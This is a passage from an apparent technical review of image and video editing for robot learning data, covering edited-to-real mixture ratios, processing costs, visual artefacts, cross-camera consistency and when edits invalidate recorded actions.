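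The Augmentron results don't show one best ratio of edited to real demonstrations. After 30,000 steps, the mixture with two edited copies for every real demonstration did 5 points better with distractors than the half-and-half mixture, but about 9 points worse in each of the other two conditions. The mixtures also differed in size, and the larger one's learning-rate schedule was designed for 45,000 steps. Tandon and colleagues rightly avoid attributing the differences to the ratio alone.

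Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, propose a way to choose the ratio before training. They trained π0 to fold clothes on mixtures ranging from no edited data to five edited demonstrations for every real one. They then compared the predicted actions with recorded ones, using held-out videos in the original style and in new visual styles. Their robustness score is

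RS = 100 · max(0, 1 − E_new(λ) / E_new(0)) · E_old(0) / E_old(λ)

E_new and E_old are the mean squared action errors on the new styles and the original style. λ sets the mix of real and edited data, and λ = 0 means real data only. The score rises when edited data reduce the error on new styles and falls when they increase the error on the original style.

| Real : edited | Error on new styles | Error on original style | Robustness score |
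|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0.0700 | 0.0021 | 0 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 56.4 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.0010 | 0.0034 | 60.3 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.0242 | 0.0037 | 36.6 |
| 1 : 4 | 0.0015 | 0.0037 | 53.9 |
| 1 : 5 | 0.0018 | 0.0048 | 41.5 |

Training on equal parts real and edited data removed nearly all of the extra error on new styles. Tong and colleagues conclude that edited data need not make the policy worse on the original style, but in their own figures the error there rose by 60–130%. The new styles have names like "dusk" and "tangerine", which resemble the prompts for the training edits. The test videos may therefore have been edited too, and if so, the low errors would be weaker evidence of how the policy performs in real scenes.

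The sharp decline at 1:3 is hard to interpret because the score recovers at 1:4, whereas too much edited data should keep hurting as its share grows. Tong and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so one bad run could be responsible. They argue instead that real and edited images conflict in this mixture, and they measure the conflict with a signal-to-noise ratio. An image network converts every frame into a list of numbers, and they find the direction in which these lists vary most. The signal-to-noise ratio is the absolute value of the average position along that direction, divided by the standard deviation. Their rule is to choose the mixture with the highest signal-to-noise ratio, as long as it contains less edited data than the mixture where that ratio collapses.

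The signal-to-noise ratio does collapse at one real image to three edited ones, but this may only reflect how the averages cancel. If real images lie at +3 on average and edited ones at −1, this mixture averages (3 − 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0, even if every edited image has the right action. The rule also fails on the second task, picking up a toy. The signal-to-noise ratio there is 0.29 with no edited data and 0.20 with equal parts, so following the rule would mean using no edits. Yet edited data raised π0's success at picking up the toy in front of new backgrounds from 5% to 85% over 20 real trials. These trials compared the chosen mixture with real data alone, not with other mixtures, so they don't show that the choice of mixture mattered.

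Tong and colleagues provide some evidence that better editing helps. Their video generator reached a peak robustness score of 60, compared with 35 for RoboEngine, 22 for another video generator and 15 for simple background replacement. However, this score measures predictions on stored videos, and the comparison favours their generator if it also produced the test styles.

Another approach is to adjust how often the policy trains on each sample. In *EMMA*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) first exclude generated videos that fail checks for depth, agreement between cameras and match with the prompt. After initial training, they give each sample a score s between 0 and 1, depending on whether the policy's predicted movement is accurate, smooth and within the joint limits. They then draw samples in proportion to 1 + 10(1 − s), so the policy trains on a sample with s = 0 eleven times as often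 as one with s = 1. They report a further 17% improvement from this method in real-robot tests. However, a faulty edit can also produce a large action error, so if an edit shifts the target and the checks miss it, the policy would train on that image more often.

### Processing time

Random textures are so much faster to apply than generated scenes that they make sense as a baseline for any training experiment. On Teoh and colleagues' hardware, GreenAug took 0.009 seconds per frame with random textures and 0.88 seconds with generated backgrounds, while the generative method with automatic masks took 2.53 seconds. Their task of putting jeans in a basket had 50 demonstrations of about 592 steps each, recorded by three cameras. Editing all 88,800 images once would take about 13 minutes with random textures, 22 hours with generated backgrounds and 62 hours with automatic masks. These times exclude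 setting up the green screen and adjusting its colour settings.

Much of the speed comes from the green screen rather than the textures. Yuan and colleagues needed 0.97 seconds per frame even for random textures without a green screen, because their program first had to segment the robot and objects. Generating a fitted scene added 1.2 seconds. They recommend their own method when computing power is available, and textures or photographs otherwise.

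Augmentron is much faster than RoboEngine because it doesn't generate every frame from scratch. Tandon and colleagues timed three methods on 30 minutes of recordings from four cameras, using eight H100 graphics cards. Augmentron took 0.93 times as long as the recordings, and RoboEngine took 16.28 times as long. Cosmos-Transfer1, a video generator, took 20.62 times as long for a single camera, and they estimate 47.57 times for all four. At these rates, making one edited copy of their nine hours of demonstrations would take about 8.5 hours with Augmentron and more than six days with RoboEngine.

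Video generation need not be the slowest part of a project, though. Tong and colleagues generated 2,129 frames in 20 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, whereas RoboEngine produced 300 frames in the same time. Editing the first frame took another three minutes. They spent about 50 hours training a single π0 policy on eight H100s.

### Why a test may need more realism than training

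All these experiments evaluate edited images as training data, but realism may matter more when the images are used for testing. A test is meant to predict how the policy will behave in a particular real scene, such as whether it will fail under blue light. The prediction is reliable only if the edited image affects the policy in the same way as real blue light. A training image only has to pair the correct movement with a different background, even if that background is visual static.

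A policy that fails when static replaces the counter might still succeed on every real counter. A failure on a convincing oak counter would be stronger evidence of trouble in a kitchen with oak counters. Crude edits can also miss a shortcut. In the experiment with two bags, π0 associated each bag with one camera's view. Covering the background with static could remove the features that identify the view, and the policy might then follow the instruction. To expose the shortcut, the tester would have to show the policy a recognisable version of the other camera's view.

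Some tests don't need realistic edits. Kim and Park only wanted to rank the policy's inputs by importance, and they got similar rankings with grey images, blur and noise. Predicting the success rate in a specific kitchen requires more realism.

This difference between testing and training is an inference, because none of these studies checked whether realistic edits predict real failures better than crude ones. Researchers could check this by testing the same policies on textures, unfitted generated scenes and fitted scenes, then running them in matching physical scenes to see which edits best predict the failures.

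Realistic edits are also more practical in a test on still images because far fewer images need editing. RoboART, the method that predicts success from the first frame, used 100 starting frames for each change, with two camera views and four candidate edits per view. Even at 2.53 seconds per image, those 800 edits would take about 34 minutes.

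## Which visual errors in the edits affect a policy?

Static behind the robot did little harm in the Augmentron experiments, so an edited image can be visibly wrong and still be useful. An error matters more when it changes how the robot or the target looks, or where they seem to be, because the policy needs that information to act. In a test, such an error can cause a false alarm if it changes the policy's action and the tester attributes the change to the intended edit, such as a new tabletop. In training, the policy can learn to use an error as a false cue if the error predicts the recorded action in edited images but never occurs in real ones.

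### Damage to the gripper or the target

Poor masks are a common cause of visual errors. *OSOR* (2026), a paper on removing objects from photographs, notes that the masks people supply are often inaccurate or incomplete. Tandon and colleagues instead projected the robot's outline from its joint positions, without enlarging it or correcting it with a segmentation model. A small calibration error would shift such an outline, cutting a strip off one side of the gripper and keeping a strip of the old background on the other.

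In a test, a gripper with a missing fingertip may look closed or appear to be in a different place, so the action can change regardless of the new background. A control edit made with the same mask would have the same missing fingertip and reveal the problem. In training, the timing of the damage matters. If segmentation fails whenever the fingers close around the can and partly disappear behind it, the damaged gripper appears just as the demonstrator starts to lift. The policy may then learn to wait for the damage before lifting, but the damage never appears in images from a real camera.

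Generators that redraw the whole scene without a mask can also distort the robot. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reports automatic checks on more than 10,000 generated robot clips from early stages of training. A check for a visible gripper rejected 7.3% of the clips, and a check for an intact arm rejected 3.5%. A general image-quality check rejected only 0.9%, so at least 6.4% of the clips passed it but failed the gripper check. A world model generated these clips from commanded movements, so an editor working from recordings may fail at a different rate.

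Training on flawed generated images can still be better than training without them. In *Beyond Viewpoint Generalization*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) used generators to turn recordings from one camera into views from 20° to either side. They trained policies on the original and generated views, then tested them on a real arm with the original camera. Across three tasks, policies trained without generated views succeeded in 8 of 60 trials. Adding views from EX-4D, a generator that often distorted the arm and the objects, raised this to 18, or to 25 when EX-4D had better depth estimates. Adding views from their own generator, RoboNVS, which kept the arm more complete, raised it to 37. The generators differ in other ways, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from distorting the robot less.

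### Leftover and missing shadows

An object changes an image beyond its own outline. *BeyondMasks* (Ekin, Sanli and colleagues, 2026) lists shadows, reflections, emitted light, the view through glass, steam, and physical traces such as ripples or footprints. Its dataset has 180 pairs of videos, half filmed and half generated, each showing a scene with and without an object. The masks cover only the object, so an editor has to find the other effects without their help. Current editors often filled the masked area well but left these effects in place. *OmniEraser* (2025) describes some editors adding artefacts shaped like the removed object and unrequested new objects, and *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) also reports unwanted changes to the background.

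If an edit removes an object but leaves its shadow, the policy may use the shadow as a landmark in place of the object, which can hide its reliance on the object. The shadow can also make a policy appear to rely on the object when it doesn't, because a shadow with nothing to cast it may be unfamiliar enough to change the policy's action.

Added objects have the opposite problem. If the pasted distractors cast no shadows and the real target does, a policy can find the target by looking for the shadow. It would do well on the edited images but learn nothing that helps with real distractors, which cast shadows too. *EffectErase* (2026) describes a video editor that draws shadows and reflections for inserted objects, which should weaken this cue. These works evaluate images and videos rather than robots, so they don't show how much a wrong shadow affects control.

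### Flicker between frames

Editing each frame separately can make the counter flicker. A policy that receives several recent frames at once can process a jumping edge as movement, and one that receives a single frame at a time may produce unsteady actions. Flicker inflates the average difference between the policy's actions on original and edited frames, as random sampling does. The tester can measure this effect by editing the same frame several times with different random seeds.

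Liang and colleagues warn that inconsistent video can mislead training even when every frame looks plausible. Flicker confined to the background may be less serious. Tandon and colleagues' noise baseline used random static that changed with every frame and differed between cameras, yet it did about as well with distractors as RoboEngine's generated scenes. They did not train a policy on steady noise, so the effect of the flicker itself is unknown.

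### Cameras that show different scenes

Editing each camera's view separately also makes the views disagree. In RoboART, for example, added objects changed shape between the two views. GreenAug's generator often failed on the wrist images in particular. One remedy is to generate all views as a single picture, as RoboVIP does. For CRAFT, Chen and colleagues put two wrist views and an outside view each in one quarter of an image, left the last quarter empty, and had the video model redraw the views together.

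In a test, a policy might work with either a wooden or a marble table but fail when the edit shows wood in one camera and marble in the other. The tester would then wrongly attribute the failure to the new material. In training, a policy might learn to ignore a camera whose edited images are often wrong, even though that camera is reliable on the real robot.

Generators that edit camera views separately differ from those that edit them jointly in image quality and variety, so comparing the two does not show how disagreement between views affects a policy. Jiang, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by working in a simulator in *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026). They restored each recorded state of a LIBERO demonstration, changed the scene's appearance, rendered one camera's view, restored the scene, and did the same for the other camera.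 The arm's path and the recorded actions stayed the same throughout.

They also kept each camera's marginal distribution fixed, which is how often that camera shows each change regardless of what the other shows. In their experiment on target position, for example, the program drew the target 10 cm from its true place in one of two perpendicular directions, d and d′. Both cameras showed the same shift in the matched condition, while one showed d and the other d′ in the mismatched condition. Each cell below gives the share of altered demonstrations in the matched condition, then in the mismatched one.

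| | Wrist camera shows d | Wrist camera shows d′ | Total for outside camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside camera shows d | 50% / 0% | 0% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Outside camera shows d′ | 0% / 50% | 50% / 0% | 50% / 50% |
| Total for wrist camera | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | |

The marginal totals are identical in the two conditions, and each camera is wrong by the same distance, equally often and in the same directions. The conditions differ only in how the two cameras' errors are paired. In the mismatched condition, the pairing puts the target's two apparent positions 14 cm apart. Any difference in success must therefore come from the pairing or from chance.

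Jiang and colleagues applied the same principle to three changes in appearance:

- **Surroundings:** the textures of the table, walls and floor, and the light's brightness and colour, were either the same in both views or drawn separately for each.
- **Ghost objects:** an object without physical substance appeared in both views or neither, or else in exactly one.
- **Target colour:** the program recoloured the target half the time, with one draw for both cameras or a separate draw for each.

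### What the mismatches cost

The main experiments used a diffusion policy with a separate small image network for each camera. Jiang and colleagues trained a new policy for every task, condition and random seed. Each policy learned from 15 demonstrations, each included in its original form and in four altered versions. The team then ran 20 trials per policy in scenes with new textures. In these trials, both cameras showed the same scene and the target's true position, so the results measure the lasting effect of training on mismatched views.

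| What differed between the cameras | Loss of success from mismatch, in points | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | −0.64 | −3.43 to 2.09 |
| Ghost objects | 0.00 | −2.53 to 2.55 |
| Target colour | −1.85 | −4.63 to 0.69 |
| Target position | 3.30 | 0.64 to 6.28 |

A negative loss means that the policies trained on mismatched views did slightly better. Drawing colours separately for each camera could have helped by adding variety. With nine new colours and the original, two cameras can show 100 colour combinations if their colours are drawn independently, but only 10 if they share a colour. The benefit of this variety may therefore offset a small penalty from the conflict between views. The net effect is still the useful figure for a team choosing between separate and joint editing.

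Of the three appearance results, the one for ghost objects has the weakest evidence. The ghost object's location was visible from both cameras in only 12–13% of the frames checked, so most of the time the policy could not have detected a conflict between the two views. By contrast, the table was visible from both cameras in 99.6% of frames and the target in about 90%.

Mismatched target positions reduced the simple average success rate over the seven tasks from 78.3% to 74.7% compared with matched shifts, and six of the seven tasks showed a loss. The result met the criterion that Jiang and colleagues set before formal training began, a 90% interval entirely above zero. The effect is small, though, and its 95% interval reaches down to 0.14 points. The study supports keeping the target's position consistent across views, but it does not establish how much worse a position error is than a colour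 error, because the interval overlaps those for appearance and a 10 cm shift is not equivalent to any particular change of colour.

Near-zero averages can also hide losses on particular tasks. Mismatched target colours lowered success by 8.0 points on putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket, with an interval from −0.3 to 16.3, but raised it by 7.7 points on putting a book in a caddy. With ACT, which combines the two cameras' features in a transformer, mismatched colours lowered success by an average of 2.19 points, with an interval from −0.52 to 5.28. The difference between ACT and the diffusion policy can't be distinguished from noise if any one of four tasks is left out, but it is still a reason not to assume that every policy tolerates mismatched colours.

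### When the wrist camera shows the wrong position

A position error lowers success far more when it first appears at test time. Jiang and colleagues took policies trained with varied but matching surroundings and shifted the target by 10 cm in the wrist view only. Success fell by 33.3 points (interval 23.8 to 41.5). It fell from 82.1% to 2.1% on the soup and sauce task, but rose slightly on one of the bowl tasks.

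A policy should use the target's position, so this fall is not evidence of a shortcut. But if an editor accidentally moves the can while replacing the tabletop, the policy reaches for the wrong place, and a tester who misses the shift concludes that the policy depended on the tabletop. An accidental shift would usually be much smaller than 10 cm, the smallest shift the study tested.

Training on the same error did less harm. Policies trained with the target shifted in the wrist view lost 5.5 points when tested on correct images, mostly on the soup and sauce task. The unaltered copies and the outside camera may have helped the policies learn the right movement.

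The error seemed to change how much the policies relied on each camera. After training on images with correct positions, blacking out the wrist camera lowered performance by 56.2 points, and blacking out the outside camera lowered it by 15.3. After training with the shifted wrist view, the drops were 42.9 and 32.8 points. Editing errors in one view may therefore teach a policy to rely more on the other, which matters when the edits are meant to correct the policy's reliance on certain cues. However, a black image is very unlike the training data, so these drops are only a rough measure of what each camera contributes.

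### Which changes a policy learns to ignore

To see what the image networks had learned to ignore, Jiang and colleagues compared the features they extracted from different images. The feature-invariance ratio is

ratio = (average distance between features of the same state in different appearances) / (average distance between features of different states in the same appearance)

Suppose repainting the table changes the features by 0.2 on average, while moving the arm and objects changes them by 1.0. The ratio is then 0.2. A lower ratio means that the features depend less on appearance relative to the physical state.

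| Training images | Ratio for surroundings | Ratio for target colour |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered only | 0.216 | 0.213 |
| Varied surroundings, matched between cameras | 0.036 | 0.157 |
| Varied surroundings, separate for each camera | 0.042 | 0.160 |
| Varied target colour, matched between cameras | 0.037 | 0.048 |
| Varied target colour, separate for each camera | 0.036 | 0.048 |

Varying the surroundings made the features much less sensitive to the surroundings but left most of their sensitivity to the target's colour, which fell sharply only when the training images varied that colour. Matching the cameras made almost no difference. A team that wants a policy to ignore a cue should therefore vary that cue, because making a policy robust to new tabletops may do little to reduce its dependence on the colour of a can.

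The ratios come from one policy per task and condition and only four moments of one demonstration. Lower feature sensitivity also did not lead to better performance. When Jiang and colleagues gave the targets colours that no policy had seen in training, the policies trained on matched colour changes did 2.0 points worse than those trained only on varied surroundings. Those trained on separate colour changes did 0.5 points better, a difference that could easily be chance.

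With matched views, varied surroundings raised success by an average of 10.0 points over training on unaltered demonstrations, with an interval from 6.8 to 13.1. The effect ranged from a loss of 11.4 points on putting a bowl in a drawer to a gain of 48.3 on the soup and sauce task. Without the soup and sauce task, the average gain over the other six is only 3.6 points. On these tasks, whether the demonstrations were augmented at all affected success more than whether the surroundings matched across cameras.

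### How far the controlled study applies

Jiang and colleagues chose their seven tasks from 16 because an unaugmented policy succeeded on each in 40–90% of 20 screening trials. The images were only 128 × 128 pixels, and the image networks were small and not pretrained. The study did not test a VLA or a real robot. A pretrained VLA may already ignore many changes in appearance, or it may react differently when its camera views conflict.

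Chance variation between training runs was also large compared with the effects. When the researchers retrained 14 policies from the reference condition, average success differed from the first batch by 5.7 points overall and by 32.5 points on the book task. The comparison of matched and mismatched positions avoids this problem because both sets of policies came from the same batch.

The simulator rendered all these errors cleanly. A recoloured can kept its exact shape, and a ghost object never wrongly covered part of the gripper, as can happen with a faulty mask. To see what a real generator does, Jiang and colleagues ran a small pilot with Cosmos-Transfer2.5, a video model that redraws recorded scenes. They processed five task segments twice, once with separate prompts and random seeds for the two cameras and once with shared ones, and labelled the ten results by hand.

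| Error in the generated pair of views | Pairs affected, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Task object looks different in the two views | 10 |
| Ghost or missing object | 8 |
| Surroundings look different | 6 |
| Distorted robot | 6 |
| Brightness or colour balance differs | 3 |
| Changed geometry | 2 |
| Change over time within a view | 2 |

In all five pairs with a shared prompt and seed, the task object still differed between views. ReShoot uses a different procedure but relies on the same kind of sharing, so its two views may also disagree. Ten hand-picked pairs cannot establish how often a generator fails, but they do show that real errors occur together. The controlled experiments did not test distorted robots, flicker or objects that turned into other objects.

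### Image quality and success at the task

A team with thousands of edited clips needs an automatic check, but ordinary image scores can miss the errors that matter. Ekin and colleagues found that edited videos could have nearly identical scores on LPIPS, a standard measure of visual difference, yet differ greatly in whether shadows and reflections remained. Jiang and colleagues tried seven image measures on five kinds of mismatch between cameras, and none of the 35 combinations met their criterion for telling matched from mismatched views. The images had such low resolution that the two views usually shared only one or two points that a program could reliably match.

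Better image and video scores sometimes go with better robot control. RoboNVS beat EX-4D on all four of Liang and colleagues' measures, and robots also succeeded more often with its views. But in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) found cases where the ranking by image scores differed from the ranking by control. They studied policies that receive a goal image, which shows how the scene should look once the task is done. An image editor makes it from the current camera image and the instruction.

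They gave goal images from nine editors to the same policy, GR-MG, in the simulated benchmark CALVIN. Their method, SGE-Goal, first locates the objects with existing detection and segmentation models. It then uses retrained versions of a small open editor to predict where the objects should end up and to draw the goal image. The table shows four of the editors. The first quality score is an average rank over 15 properties, so lower is better. The second comes from I2I-Bench, a general editing benchmark where higher is better.

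| Editor | Average quality rank | I2I-Bench score | Success, one step | Success, five steps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGE-Goal (FLUX.1 Kontext) | 3.18 | 0.616 | 73.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 2.65 | 0.707 | 63.3% | 4.4% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 5.09 | 0.716 | 60.2% | 3.4% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext without retraining | 7.33 | 0.449 | 50.3% | 2.6% |

SGE-Goal led to the most successful policy, although Gemini had the best average rank and GPT Image the best I2I-Bench score. Each quality score still had a rank correlation of about 0.67 with success across the nine editors, and the worst editors did badly on both quality and success.

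Success correlated strongly with whether the edit involved the right object (rank correlation 0.92) and whether the object ended up in the right place (0.90), but only weakly with photorealism (0.25). Familiarity with the simulator does not explain SGE-Goal's lead, although it had the advantage of training on CALVIN images. When Chatterjee and colleagues retrained the same editor without the position masks, one-step success was 50.7%, about the same as with no retraining.

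The ranking changed in the Bridge scenes of the simulator SIMPLER. Gemini came first with 12 successes in 96 trials, against 10 and 8 for the two versions of SGE-Goal, but these differences are too small to rank them reliably. Success again had almost no correlation with photorealism (0.02) but correlated strongly with choosing the right object (0.85).

These results are for goal images, which show the policy where an object should go. A goal image with the wrong object or place gives the policy the wrong goal, however realistic it looks. An edited observation, which shows the policy where things are now, also has to put the target in the right place. But the study did not test whether a policy responds to an unrealistic tabletop in its camera view as it would to a real one.

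## When does an edit change the correct action?

Most methods for editing robot recordings keep the recorded actions, which works only if the recorded movement would still be right in the edited scene. Chen and colleagues stated in their GenAug paper the assumption that the original image and all its edited versions have the same correct action. They warned that a collision or physical inconsistency in the edited scene can make the recorded action wrong.

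A scene usually allows more than one good movement, so the condition is easiest to write with a set. Let A(s, ℓ) be the set of acceptable actions in scene s under instruction ℓ. If the edited image shows scene s′ and comes with instruction ℓ′, the recorded action a is still a valid label when

a ∈ A(s′, ℓ′)

How realistic an edited image looks doesn't determine whether its action label is still valid. Adding static behind the robot leaves the label valid, but putting a cup's handle on the wrong side makes it invalid, even if the image looks flawless. The mistake doesn't show up during training because no robot performs the recorded movement in the edited scene, and the training error still falls as the policy learns to reproduce the wrong movement.

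### Four edits to one recorded grasp

Suppose a robot with a two-fingered gripper picks up a white cup by its handle and puts it on a tray. The table is white, and the instruction is "put the white cup on the tray".

| Edit | Recorded movement | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The table becomes wooden | Still right | Still right |
| The cup becomes blue | Still right | Must name the new colour |
| The cup gets a differently shaped handle | Probably wrong | Still right |
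| A box appears in the arm's path | Wrong | Still right |

Changing the table is the safest of the four edits. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives a recoloured counter as its example of an edit that can preserve the action. Tandon and colleagues designed Augmentron for edits of this kind, so it can copy the actions, instruction and timing unchanged. The cup must still stay where it was, and the policy must be able to see it. If the edit turned a dark table white, the recorded movement would still be correct, but the policy might not be able to find a white cup against it.

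Changing the cup from white to blue doesn't change the correct grasp, but the instruction to fetch the white cup no longer matches the scene. A policy trained on the edited frame with the old instruction would learn to fetch a blue cup when someone asks for a white one. If a second cup on the table were white, the old instruction would require a different movement. Rewriting the instruction to ask for the blue cup solves both problems, unless another blue cup is already in view.

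Kim and colleagues tested both roles of colour on real robots with ReShoot, their method for redrawing whole demonstrations. In one experiment, they recorded 43 demonstrations of a robot putting a red cube on a tray, then redrew each with a blue cube and changed the instruction to match. When both cubes were on the table and the instruction was to move the blue one, a policy trained on the recordings and the redrawn episodes succeeded in 9 of 21 trials, while a policy trained on the recordings alone succeeded in none. With only the red cube present, the redrawn episodes may have done harm (10 successes in 20 trials, against 14 without them), though the difference could be due to chance. The team did not report trials that asked for the red cube with both in view, so the policy may have tended to move the blue cube regardless of the instruction.

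In the other experiment, colour was irrelevant to the task. All 100 demonstrations used black objects, and ReShoot redrew each one in seven other colours. Success with newly coloured objects rose from 0 to 19 of 40 trials, while success with black objects stayed about the same. Recolouring therefore changed a task-relevant factor for only one of the two robots.

ReShoot rewrites the instruction from the edited text description, without using the finished video. If the video model fails to turn a cube blue, for example, the new instruction refers to a blue cube that isn't in the video.

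A new handle is harder because it changes where the fingers can make contact. The recorded movement may still work if the robot held the cup by its rim, but a grasp on the handle depends on the handle's position, width and angle. GenAug avoided much of this difficulty by using a suction gripper that came down from above. Chen and colleagues could replace a basket with a bucket as long as the bucket was centred where the basket had been, because the point of contact hardly moved. ReShoot keeps shape edits roughly within the recorded outlines, which limits the error but also rules out a very different handle.

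If an edit adds a box in the arm's path, the recorded motion is no longer correct, because the demonstrator would have gone around the box. GenAug removes an added object if its bounding box overlaps the target or the receptacle in the image. This keeps the object from occupying the same space as the cup or the tray, but the object could still block the arm's path between them. A stricter check would compare the object's position in three dimensions with the arm's whole recorded path.

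Some edits change both the action and the instruction. If the cup becomes a bottle, the robot needs a different grasp and the instruction needs a different noun. When ROSIE replaced a drawer with a sink, the instruction changed but the original movement could be reused, because a can goes into either from above. Gao and colleagues point out that such reuse works only when the new geometry supports the old motion.

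### Swapping the object while keeping the grasp

*Pose6DAug* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) replaces the object in the robot's hand without changing the recorded movement. The method is meant for objects on which a policy keeps failing. It takes a successful demonstration with a similar object, such as another bottle, and replaces that object with the difficult one.

First, the model SAM3D builds a 3D mesh of the new object from a single image. The program then aligns this mesh with a mesh of the original object, so that any position and orientation of the original also applies to the new object.

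The program then works out where the object was at every moment. Position and orientation together make up the object's 6D pose, with three numbers for each. On a real robot, the program estimates the pose once, in the first frame, using a depth camera. The object stays still until the gripper closes at time t_g. After that, the program assumes that the object is rigidly attached to the gripper and calculates its pose from the gripper's:

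T_o(t) = T_e(t) · T_e(t_g)⁻¹ · T_o(t_g)

T_o is the object's pose and T_e is the gripper's. The last two terms give the object's pose relative to the gripper at the moment of the grasp, and the first applies this relation to the gripper's current pose. Suppose the gripper closes 12 cm above the table and the cup's centre is directly below it, at 8 cm. If the gripper then rises to 30 cm without turning, the cup's centre is at 26 cm. This calculation works even when the fingers hide the cup from the cameras, but it is wrong if the cup slips.

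The new object may be too short for the gripper to reach, so the program can stretch the mesh vertically until the recorded grasp fits. To add variety, it also rotates the mesh randomly and moves it slightly along the gripper's line of approach. It then erases the original object from each camera's video, fills the gap by inpainting, renders the mesh at the calculated pose and pastes the recorded robot on top. Every camera shows the same object in the same place, with the fingers in front of it where they should be.

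Lee and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T-1.5, a VLA, on these edited demonstrations. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on data from VACE and from MimicGen. VACE is a video editor, which they applied to each camera view separately. MimicGen adapts the robot's movement in a simulator and keeps only successful runs. The simulated task was to move an object from a kitchen counter into a cabinet, and the real one was to put an object in a basket.

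| Data for fine-tuning | Eight difficult objects, simulated | Four new objects, real robot |
|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 15 of 160 | 12 of 120 |
| MimicGen | 9 of 160 | – |
| VACE | 24 of 160 | 10 of 120 |
| Pose6DAug, new object only | 22 of 160 | – |
| Pose6DAug, original object with altered pose and size | 25 of 160 | – |
| Pose6DAug, complete | 34 of 160 | 30 of 120 |

On the real robot, Pose6DAug clearly beat both the base policy and VACE. VACE's edits also kept the recorded actions, and the policy trained on them got the same extra training, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

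The simulated results are weaker evidence that accurate geometry was responsible. When the program swapped in the new object without changing its pose or size, the policy did no better than with VACE. Changing only the original object worked about as well, even though the policy then never saw the new one. The complete method's lead over VACE in simulation could also be due to chance. MimicGen did poorly partly because it produced only 44 successful demonstrations, while each of the other methods produced 176 edited ones.

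The 16.5% improvement claimed in the abstract matches a relative increase in success rate, from 21.2% with VACE to 24.7%, for unfamiliar object categories in episodes that the base policy had failed. Over all simulated episodes, including those the base policy could already do, the success rate went from 47.2% to 49.5%, which is within the margin of error.

Lee and colleagues also measured how far they could alter an object before the recorded grasp became implausible. Tilting it by up to 30° or turning it by 45–135° caused no problems. Moving it 10 mm beyond the range in the demonstrations made the grasp implausible in 24 of 56 cases, and shrinking it to 80–90% of the fitted size did so in all 8. The limits on position and size are tight for a method that swaps one household object for another. The tolerance for rotation probably doesn't extend to a cup held by its handle, because turning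 the cup moves the handle away from the fingers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting the mesh can't help when the new object needs a different kind of grasp.

A mesh also contains no information about weight or friction. An empty cup and a full one can look the same from the side, but the full one may need a firmer grip and a slower, level path.

### Generating a new movement along with the image

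When the recorded action no longer fits, the alternative is to compute a new one. MimicGen does this by preserving the relation between gripper and object. According to the description in *MESA* (2026), it calculates

T_rel(t) = T_o(t)⁻¹ · T_e(t)

from the recording and then, for an object at a new pose T̃_o, the new gripper pose

T̃_e(t) = T̃_o(t) · T_rel(t)

Pose6DAug uses the gripper's path to locate the object. MimicGen does the reverse and computes the gripper's path from the object's new pose. If a cup is moved 10 cm left, the grasping movement also shifts 10 cm left, and if the cup is turned by 90°, the movement turns with it.

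CRAFT, from Chen and colleagues, applies a similar procedure to two-armed robots. The program uses printed markers on the real objects to place those objects in its simulator, and people label where each arm's subtasks begin and end. The program then changes the objects' positions and orientations, adapts each subtask's movement to match, and discards any simulated run in which the task fails.

CRAFT can also convert a demonstration from one robot to another. It calculates the gripper positions from the first robot's joint angles, then finds joint angles that put the second robot's grippers in the same places. In simulation, policies trained on 100 demonstrations recorded with the second robot averaged 61% success over three tasks. Policies trained on 100 converted demonstrations averaged 13%, and those trained on 1,000 generated demonstrations with varied object positions, lighting and backgrounds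 averaged 86%. On real robots, policies trained on the recorded, converted and generated demonstrations succeeded in 10, 7 and 48 of 60 trials, respectively.

In simulation, a converted demonstration helped much less than a recorded one, and CRAFT made up for this by producing many varied demonstrations. Poor images may explain part of this difference. On the bowl-stacking task, success was 21.6% when the video model worked from edges and 10.3% when it worked from the raw simulator images, with the same movements in both cases. Chen and colleagues didn't train a policy on 1,000 recorded demonstrations, so their results don't show that generated data are better than the same amount of recorded data.

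Running the movement in a simulator checks the action, but the check's reliability depends on how accurate the simulator's physics is. A cup that stays in a simulated gripper may slip from a real one. The filter checks whether the task succeeded, so a run in which the arm brushed against a box could still pass.

Moving a recorded grasp to a new place also doesn't produce a new way of grasping. Gao and colleagues name shape-dependent grasps as a limit of MimicGen's approach. They also describe DemoGen, which moves the contact part of a demonstration with the object and replans the free movement between contacts. Such a planner could route the arm around the added box. *R2RDreamer* (2026) likewise edits a recorded scene and its actions together in three dimensions, without a simulator, and uses a video model to fill the gaps. *RoboRecast* (2026) is the closest match for the cup with a new handle,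 since it adapts demonstrations of putting a mug in a drawer to mugs with different shapes.

### Written rules for keeping a label valid

A team that edits thousands of frames needs to decide in advance which changes preserve the label. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, wrote unusually detailed rules for this. Their model estimates from images how far a task has progressed, and a separate policy that controls the robot uses this estimate as a reward while it learns by trial and error.

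A frame's label is its position in a successful demonstration, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Harmless edits keep the label, and edits that show a failure reverse its sign. A frame 60% of the way through has the label 0.6. It keeps 0.6 if the background changes but gets −0.6 if the gripper now holds the wrong object. The rules for harmless edits include the following:

- The robot's joints, gripper position and gripper opening must stay as they were.
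- A new distractor must not stand next to the gripper or the target.
- An edit must not remove any object or container that the task needs.
- Colour changes apply only to objects other than the target, with an extra safeguard when the instruction names a colour.
- Background changes start with the first frame, so that the scene doesn't suddenly change in the middle of the task.

Rules limit when a failure edit can start. For example, an edit that shows the robot failing to let go of an object may start only at the stage where the robot should release it. If a task has several valid targets, the program avoids swapping objects where it can, because the swapped-in object might also be a valid target.

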